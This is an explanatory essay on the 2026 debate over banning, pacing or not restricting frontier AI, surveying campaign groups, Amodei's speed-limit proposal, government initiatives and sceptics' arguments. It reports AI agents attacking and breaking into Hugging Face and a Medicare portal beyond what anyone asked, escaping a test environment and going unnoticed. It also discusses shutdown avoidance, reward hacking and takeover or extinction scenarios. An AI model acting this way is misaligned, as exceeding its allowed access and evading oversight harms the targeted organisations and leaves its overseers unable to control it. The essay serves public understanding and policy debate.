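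Nobody can run an experiment that would settle whether a system meets this definition, or whether it could disempower humanity, which is the American test. Regulators would have to infer the answer from lesser abilities, which helps explain why both texts also restrict precursors. Prosecutors would probably rely mainly on the lists of precursors, which are also the parts of the bills that come closest to banning AI that companies use now.

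### What the campaign groups want

ControlAI focuses on legislators, giving them briefings and draft laws. It wants to outlaw superintelligence and the most direct routes to it, but leave most other AI legal. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposed preventing superintelligence for 20 years while countries built institutions that could handle it.

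MIRI wants a much wider halt. Its leaders think nobody can say how capable an AI can become before it is dangerous, so they would stop frontier development everywhere, well short of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would put any cluster of more than eight of the best 2024 chips under international monitoring and ban publishing research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train. They would keep the halt until somebody understood the problem far better than anyone does now. They hope, among other things, that biologically enhanced human researchers might eventually solve it.

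PauseAI is a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023 and is best known for street protests. It asks governments for a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems. The pause would last until developers could show that their systems were safe and governments had put them under democratic control.

Of the proposed bans, the Future of Life Institute's has the broadest coalition behind it and the narrowest scope. Its 2025 statement covers only superintelligence, not the models that come before it. Under those terms, a company could keep training stronger systems until it approached superintelligence, if anyone could identify that threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants companies to stop training stronger systems now.

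## Those who share the fear but would slow development, not ban it

Many of the people who train the most capable AI systems share MIRI's fear but keep training them. Evan Hubinger, who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, still leads alignment research at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, signed the 2023 statement on extinction but opposes a halt. He wants training to continue, but more slowly.

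Leicht (2026), who writes about AI policy, distinguishes pacing from a pause in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. A pause stops progress and restarts it later, possibly from a worse position, while pacing means choosing a speed and adjusting it to how well security and institutions are coping. Leicht complains that nobody has settled what pacing would involve in practice, which makes it easy to support and hard to carry out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, treats slowing down as part of safety work in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He writes that safe development depends on progress in making new capabilities safe, the ability to measure risk, and the ability to hold capabilities back when safety requires it.

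### Why they keep building

The most common defence is that others will build the technology anyway. Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming whatever the company does, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier of its development. It calls this a "calculated bet" in the constitution it published for its AI model Claude.

One company's caution does little good if its rivals are careless, so Amodei also has a theory of how safety practices spread, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

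Amodei admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this is a bad trade-off. He thinks Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence while also drawing them towards better safety practices, and that even the best of those practices are far from good enough. Amodei's recruitment story suggests that safety practices can spread between companies, but a widely adopted practice can still fail on a superintelligence.

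Developers also argue that researchers need capable models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. That year's models could barely act as agents and were not capable of much deception. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that even an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger.

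This is a good argument for slowing down now, but a weaker one for building the next model. If researchers already have more to study than they can get through, development could stop here while they study it. A developer might reply that stronger systems will fail in new ways that researchers can learn about only by building those systems. But prohibitionists make the same point when they argue that lessons from weak systems may not carry over to a dangerous one.

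The benefits matter to Amodei personally. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anyone who believes that will think a long halt would also lead to deaths. Slowing development would sacrifice fewer of these benefits than halting it, since he expects progress to seem fast even then.

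The remaining reason is that if some developers stop, others will take the lead, and Amodei worries most about authoritarian states doing so. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January he argued China was several years behind in mass-producing them and that those years would probably be the critical ones. Such a lead also lets a country slow down somewhat without being overtaken.

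In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. He also points out that Amodei warns in the same essay that AI could escape human control, in which case an American superintelligence might not obey Americans. It matters little to someone who mainly fears extinction which country builds an AI that kills everyone, so Amodei's argument works for them only if American developers are more likely to succeed at alignment, or readier to stop if they fail.

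### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a joint appeal asking the American government for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number of signatories soon reached 1,171. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. Society might need more time, but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

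The letter calls for a mechanism for slowing AI development that governments and companies could use if they had to. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it does not mention extinction, so people with very different fears could sign it. The comments some of them added show the range. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the letter would create common knowledge, so that each company would know that the others also saw a possible need to coordinate. He also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

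### Amodei's plan

Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. In June, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that AI advances much faster than legislation. He wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make developers test for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

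By September Amodei wanted development itself to slow down, for two reasons. He said AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He also pointed to the OpenAI incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a catastrophe far short of extinction, but he expected the scale of damage to grow from there if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

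The September essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes certain kinds of coordination difficult.
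3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf nonetheless objected to letting the head of the leading company decide how fast everyone should develop AI.

On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This power would cover training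 and internal use as well as commercial release, so Amodei accepts the part of the prohibitionists' case that says a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it.

The law would also set what Amodei calls a speed limit. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, which would go on without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei writes that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. A ban on all self-improvement would be hard to define, because companies have for years used AI for routine parts of AI development, such as writing code to filter training data. A waiting period avoids some of that difficulty, but it restricts only capabilities research. Inspectors would still have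 to distinguish that from safety research, which would be hard because some projects are both.

He would let American states pass stricter rules in most areas, and people could still sue a company that followed the law if its carelessness caused harm.

Anthropic has voluntarily taken some of these steps in a weaker form, including a waiting period of 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 Amodei recommends for everyone. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January, which Amodei says helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) links the shorter wait to investor pressure. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that month. But the shorter wait also fits Amodei's argument about competition, since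 a voluntary wait doesn't hold back his rivals as a law would.

The evaluators' independence has limits too. Liam Byrne, an MP, told the prime minister on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in one evaluator's published findings, according to Byrne's transcript of the hearing. Evaluators who can see everything may judge a company well, but if they cannot publish what they saw, the public has to take their word for it.

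### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

Governments began to talk about pacing AI development in September, when the United Nations General Assembly opened in New York. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

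The Future of Life Institute welcomed these calls but wanted more. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, sets out what the institute thinks every country should do immediately:

- license AI systems before development and again before release, and make companies guarantee that they are safe and controllable
- hold companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if the harm is significant
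- halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement
- exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from the national market

Under both this plan and Amodei's, a government could refuse to allow a model, but the burden of proof differs. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, would make the company guarantee safety before it starts. Under Amodei's law, the company would have to assess the risk, but the government would have to find that risk unacceptable before it could intervene. Aguirre would also halt recursive self-improvement, while Amodei would slow it. The demand for market exclusion addresses a problem that Amodei's plan for domestic law leaves open, which is that a country without frontier developers has nobody to inspect. Such a country does have customers whom the companies want to reach.

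Andy Burnham made his proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four "guardrails" for it:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
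2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told MPs that the experts in the third guardrail might work inside the companies, much as Amodei proposes. He said people at leading developers, including Anthropic, had told him governments needed to intervene. In a letter he read out, the AI Security Institute also warned that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it called this uncertain too. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the institute will publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

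The compact includes no waiting period or ban, and so far it is only a set of principles. Its effect would depend largely on how strictly governments read the first guardrail. If people must always be able to step in, the compact would seem to forbid a superintelligence built by present methods, since nobody knows how to guarantee that people could control it. A looser reading would require only that companies monitor their systems and have an off switch.

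### Whether a developer has the right to proceed

Prohibitionists find it outrageous that someone would admit to a 10% chance of killing everyone and go back to work. Mowshowitz writes more mildly in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should presumably stop, and needs "a damn good reason" to continue. He also calls such work "deontologically evil", meaning wrong in itself, even if the builder hopes for a better result. Nobody would let a company run a 10% risk of killing its neighbours because a competitor might run a larger one.

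Amodei replies that the probability depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it, so he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks people can make the risk very small with the right choices. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

Mowshowitz answers that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices would make the risk very small. Mowshowitz has a point, since Hubinger said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which makes the claim more a hope than a finding. The promise to stop is also vague, because Amodei does not say what evidence would persuade him. And the company making that judgement would lose an enormous amount of money if it decided to stop.

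His reply is stronger against the claim that stopping would make people safe. If other companies carried on, one developer's quitting would leave most of the danger in place and might add to it. But the objection is also partly about consent, because the people whose lives are at stake have not agreed to the gamble, however carefully a company runs it. Amodei's proposed law would partly address this by letting an elected government block a model, but the companies decide until such a law exists.

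### What a short wait would buy

Many critics agree with Amodei about the danger but think his remedy is far too small. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After seeing the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

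The true delay would probably be shorter than that, because researchers would keep working with the older model during each wait. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models this effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He estimates that 14-day waits would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this. These estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and they depend on the group's assumptions about how fast AI will speed up research.

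Even so, they expose a gap in Amodei's plan. He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland estimates that the wait Amodei proposes would add a few months at most. The rest would have to come from longer waits or from the government's power to block models. Amodei provides for both. He calls Anthropic's 14-day wait a "first small step" and says the company may extend it. But officials would need a reliable way to tell when a model was too dangerous, and Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is good enough for them to avoid contested judgements. He would still rather have the government make those judgements than the companies. He would also cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which would not require judging each model.

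More time doesn't guarantee a solution either. The AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and nobody has reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

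### What rivals would do

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about a halt because they have different expectations of what rivals would do. Suppose, for illustration, that careful developers who proceed slowly have a 10% chance of killing everyone. If they stop and a careless rival builds superintelligence instead, the chance is 20%. If everyone stops, the chance is close to zero for as long as the halt lasts.

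Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that rivals would also stop will prefer a halt to pacing, which carries a 10% risk of disaster. A halt carries a 20% risk if a rival continues, so this person puts its overall risk at 20% of 20%, or 4%. Someone who thinks there is only a 20% chance that rivals would stop puts it at 80% of 20%, or 16%, and will prefer pacing. Both accept the same estimates of how dangerous the technology is. Someone who put the chance that rivals would stop at 50% would be indifferent.

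The calculation leaves out the benefits of AI and the dangers of a world dominated by an authoritarian power, both of which would favour continuing. It also assumes that careful developers are safer than careless ones, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that anyone who builds a superintelligence with present methods will kill everyone. On that view, a careful developer can stop without making the world less safe, whatever its rivals do.

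A country or company could also stop temporarily and see who follows. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that a single company stop work on capabilities, move those staff to alignment and products, and start training again if no one else pauses. He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause but opposes a campaign focused on persuading companies to stop alone. Irving concedes that the condition makes the promise harder to keep in one respect, because the company would have to interpret ambiguous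 signals from its rivals, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

Amodei would not pause AI development before others do. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but in December he said he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

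## The case that extinction by AI is very unlikely

Prohibitionists and advocates of pacing disagree about the remedy, but both think AI could well kill everyone. Sceptics think this is very unlikely, although few consider AI harmless. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), accepts that at least some AI companies sincerely fear what they are building. He finds it terrifying that they keep building it, but tells his readers not to worry about extinction.

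### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who expect machines to take over confuse being clever with wanting power. He wrote in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors". The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun explained the confusion in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* in 2019. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate one another, so people assume that an intelligent machine would want to dominate too, even though it has no such ancestry.

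In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. Alexander answered in October, and on 23 November Pinker replied at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). The reply opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's two endings, a superintelligence waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, then exterminates humanity for getting in its way.

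The usual reply to Pinker is that an AI could be dangerous without wanting to dominate anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists several routes to disaster that don't require a hostile AI, such as badly specified objectives and human misuse of a system that works as intended. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical account of the exchange, Alexander thinks machines can acquire goals their builders didn't intend, by generalising wrongly or finding shortcuts to a reward. Pinker's argument is a good objection to the robot villains of films, but it doesn't show that training will give machines harmless aims.

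Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, goes further in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He argues that computers have no goals except those people give them, and that even a superintelligence would wait for instructions. His example is the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. For a test, OpenAI had disabled the model's safeguards and told it to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The model reasoned that Hugging Face's collection of security programs might help, and got in through flaws in both companies' systems. Kaplan points out that it then used its freedom only to finish its task and report the results.

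He is right that this was not a rebellion, but the machine did pursue its task by means nobody approved, which is what prohibitionists mainly fear. Companies also leave today's agents to work alone for hours or days, so the agents don't spend much time waiting for instructions.

Pinker also objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals to people and on to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Kaplan adds that self-improvement must run into limits, just as a programmer can't make a web browser so fast that it fetches a page before somebody asks for it.

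Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, says his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent," in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. Mental abilities tend to correlate in humans, and researchers have found the same pattern in rats and primates. Alexander sees it across generations of AI, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best. He accepts that improvement will level off eventually, but sees no reason for it to stop just short of human ability.

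The evidence so far favours Alexander. By his account, he and Pinker disagreed in 2022 about whether larger models would learn to solve simple problems that GPT-3 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Pinker guessed that they would not. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could do the trophy sum, and by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

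Pinker's point about experiments has held up better. A brilliant mathematician can prove a theorem just by thinking, but nobody can work out how a new virus will spread through a population that way. That takes time, equipment and physical trials, and an AI would need these far more to kill everyone than to do mathematics.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

In the prohibitionists' argument, the danger comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any aim gives a system reason to seek power. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), argues that this idea cannot support their conclusion. He starts from a version of the argument by Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises:

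1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until all of humanity is disempowered.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

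Instrumental convergence supports both the premise that alignment is hard and the premise that misaligned systems will seek power. Thorstad separates the claim that things like money and power would help an agent achieve almost any goal from the claim that many agents will therefore pursue them. The second claim does not follow from the first, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

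Carlsmith's conclusion depends on a still stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue things like power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Most people want money, but few rob banks to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

The informal argument for danger from AI is that developers will release misaligned systems, which will then seize power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but would threaten no one. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed that harm.

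The failures researchers have observed are much milder than extinction. One program, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad notes that these were very simple systems, whereas language models understand a good deal about what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said no and gave the right moral reasons.

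There is also a mathematical case, which rests on theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their model agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward R(s) in each state s. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V*(s, γ) is the total the agent would collect, starting from s, if it always chose the best action. Because nobody knows in advance what the agent's rewards will be, Turner and colleagues take an average, E, over the possibilities. They then define the power of a state as:

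Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, so power measures only the reward the agent can still get. The fraction at the front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options give an agent more power under "most" rewards. "Most" means that if any set of rewards is shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the state with more options as favour the one with fewer. An agent that is switched off has only one option, to stay off. Suppose a very patient agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, each with a different reward, and one of them is shutdown. The highest reward falls on shutdown in a tenth of the shuffles, so in the other nine tenths the agent does better by avoiding it. Turner and colleagues conjecture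 that such agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad accepts the theorems but makes three objections to this use of them. First, an agent that avoids shutdown is not necessarily trying to disempower humanity. In the model, power means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, which could include saving the whales.

Second, if the theorems predicted how real agents behave, the danger would be easy to remove. Designers could replace the shutdown state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland would contain more options than the rest of the agent's world, so the theorems imply that most agents would go there. An intelligent agent would presumably notice that Dreamland's states are all much the same, but if so, counting states is a poor way to predict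 what it will do about shutdown.

Thorstad's last objection is to the shuffling. An agent acts on the values it has, so other arrangements matter only if it could easily have ended up with them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it wasn't luck that kept him from being one, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random, and neither does AI training.

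These objections refute the claim that mathematics has shown that AI will seek catastrophic power. They do not show that the danger is small, and Thorstad gives no estimate of it. He may also ask for too much by requiring that a wide range of agents behave this way, since a single bad system could be enough if it were far ahead of all the others.

The conversation with GPT-4o is Thorstad's weakest evidence, because a model's answer to a moral question may not predict what it will do during a long task. The models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 could presumably have explained why that was wrong. Still, no system's behaviour that year came close to the degree of misalignment that he says the argument requires.

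Even a machine that sought power might keep people alive. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that an agent wanting to preserve its options could lose some by disempowering humans, since it would have fewer agents to interact with. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* compares humans to bees, which people look after because they are useful. An AI might likewise keep humans in case they became useful later. But beekeepers decide how many bees to keep and in what conditions, so the comparison is a better argument against extinction than against disempowerment.

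### The difficulty of killing everyone

Marcus asks how an AI that wanted everyone dead would kill them all. He has never seen anyone who fears extinction explain with any sophistication how motive and superintelligence together would lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt but finds its account of the killing unconvincing. In his view, such writers know nothing about how wars work and underrate people's ability to fight back. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take the danger more seriously, agree that extinction needs its own explanation, because people live in many places and circumstances and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster.

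In 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The paper examines whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate.

Nuclear war could kill billions, but it seems the least likely to kill everyone. Nine countries have about 12,000 warheads between them. Vermeer and colleagues concluded that even if an AI set off all of them, people are too numerous and scattered for the explosions and fallout to reach everybody. Smoke from burning cities would darken the sky and ruin harvests, but probably less than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs did.

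A pathogen spreads by itself, but to cause extinction it must both reach people and kill them. If one infected 99% of the world's 8.2 billion people and killed 99% of those it infected, about 163 million people would survive. Even a disease that reached everyone and killed 99.99% would leave about 820,000 survivors.

An attacker could release several pathogens at once. If each of five killed 98% of people, and surviving one didn't make a person more likely to survive the others, only about 26 people would be left. But the same people would tend to escape all five, because isolation would protect submarine crews and the inhabitants of remote islands from each disease. If the same 1% of humanity stayed out of reach each time, 82 million people would survive. *AI 2027* seems to account for this difficulty, because the AI in its scenario releases a dozen biological weapons and then sends drones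 after the survivors.

Changing the climate would affect people on islands too. Some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and some of these stay in the air for thousands of years. Enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. But an AI would need factories to produce them on an enormous scale, and people would have a chance to notice the factories and shut them down.

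According to Vermeer and colleagues, an AI could succeed by any of these routes only if it aimed at extinction, controlled the physical systems involved, persuaded people to help or hid what it was doing, and survived with nobody left to maintain it. They could not describe any scenario in which AI was definitely an extinction threat, but they couldn't rule one out.

The requirement that an AI aim at extinction excludes the scenario most campaigners fear, in which people die as a side effect. A machine that already ran the world's industry could also take as long as it needed to kill the last survivors. The physical difficulties are therefore mainly an argument against a sudden attack by an AI that still depends on people, and a much weaker one once machines can build and repair everything they need.

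### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

According to Robbins, Pinker sees AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against catastrophe, while Alexander expects people to hand control of both to machines. Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, had argued in the magazine Noema in 2023 that this reliance protects humans. They begin by denying that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. As a counterexample, they write that the spread of plants in the late Devonian period changed the atmosphere and probably contributed to the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.

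They argue that when one species has driven another to extinction, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment, and that AI cannot do any of these on its own. People supply its energy, raw materials, chips and networks, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only if machines took over the whole chain of production, including mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres. Each big step towards that would give people a chance to see the danger growing and intervene, as would any move by governments to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

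The Devonian example cuts both ways, since the plants killed other species only as a side effect.

Parts of the essay are also out of date. It described the AI of 2023 as easily fooled and sometimes incapable of basic causal reasoning, a description that poorly fits systems that solve famous problems in mathematics. The point about AI's dependence on people has held up much better, since people still mine the metals, build the chip factories and maintain the power stations.

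In 2026, people also had mixed success at noticing warnings in time. Hugging Face detected the model that broke in, but OpenAI was slow to notice its own runaway agents, which were not superintelligent. Richards and colleagues consider that an AI might manipulate people into building things for it, and they recommend methods that already work against fraud, such as public education and software that detects deception. These would help against today's systems, but there is much less reason to expect them to work against a machine far more persuasive than any human.

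Noticing a checkpoint would also be useless unless people were willing to stop there. Every step towards an automated economy would make money for somebody, and a country that stopped would worry about others that did not. Samuel Butler saw the same problem in 1863. A government that relied on checkpoints would do well to decide beforehand which developments should trigger a stop and who could order it.

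### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader reason for thinking there would be time. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to reject the tendency, common among both optimists and pessimists, to treat AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species, not to suggest that AI is unimportant.

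A new method changes little until companies turn it into products, customers learn to use them and organisations change how they work. Electric power took about 40 years to transform factories, because owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. They also think a system prone to misreading an instruction to make paperclips would fail at many smaller jobs first, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important.

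By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had joined Rishi Bommasani in founding an organisation to study how AI affects society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and want evidence on whether it could repeatedly improve itself. But they still expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what the technology can do. They think many heads of AI companies take its potential seriously but ignore these bottlenecks.

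Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will remake the whole economy within a few years, but it offers less protection against an accident at the company that builds the model. The escape of OpenAI's model from a test environment did not depend on how many hospitals or banks had adopted it. AI also speeds up research inside AI companies, where managers have strong reasons to adopt it quickly. Slow adoption would matter more after an escape, because a system would have much less to take over if people still ran the factories, ports and laboratories than it would in an automated economy.

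### Other dangers

Most sceptics worry about some form of AI disaster. Richards and colleagues think an AI could accidentally contribute to millions of deaths, for example if a government built it into a nuclear weapons system. They think an unreliable program is more likely to cause this than a superintelligence. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) argues that the real danger from AI is mundane, citing as evidence an OpenAI agent's breach of a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people.

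Some of their arguments apply only to literal extinction. A plague that left 820,000 people alive would prove Marcus right about annihilation but would still be the worst disaster in history. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish extinction from disempowerment, which does not depend on how many people survive, and from a collapse in which survivors can never rebuild a viable civilisation.

Pinker's and Thorstad's arguments apply more broadly. If machines have no drive to dominate, and no other reason to seek power on a catastrophic scale, they are unlikely to take control from people by force or deceit. But people might still give up control voluntarily, as in the passage that troubled Joy. The machines' dependence on human workers would protect people from this only while it lasted.

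### Policies without a ban on capability

Sceptics generally want governments to prepare for AI's failures and regulate its uses, and would let developers keep making it more capable. Kapoor and colleagues want several defences, including alignment, but put resilience first because they think it is the most neglected. Resilience could mean repairing software flaws faster, watching for new diseases and making sure that hospitals and power grids can run if an AI system fails. Kapoor and colleagues also want serious reform of the institutions that organise knowledge, work and government, so that these keep working as AI changes the conditions around them.

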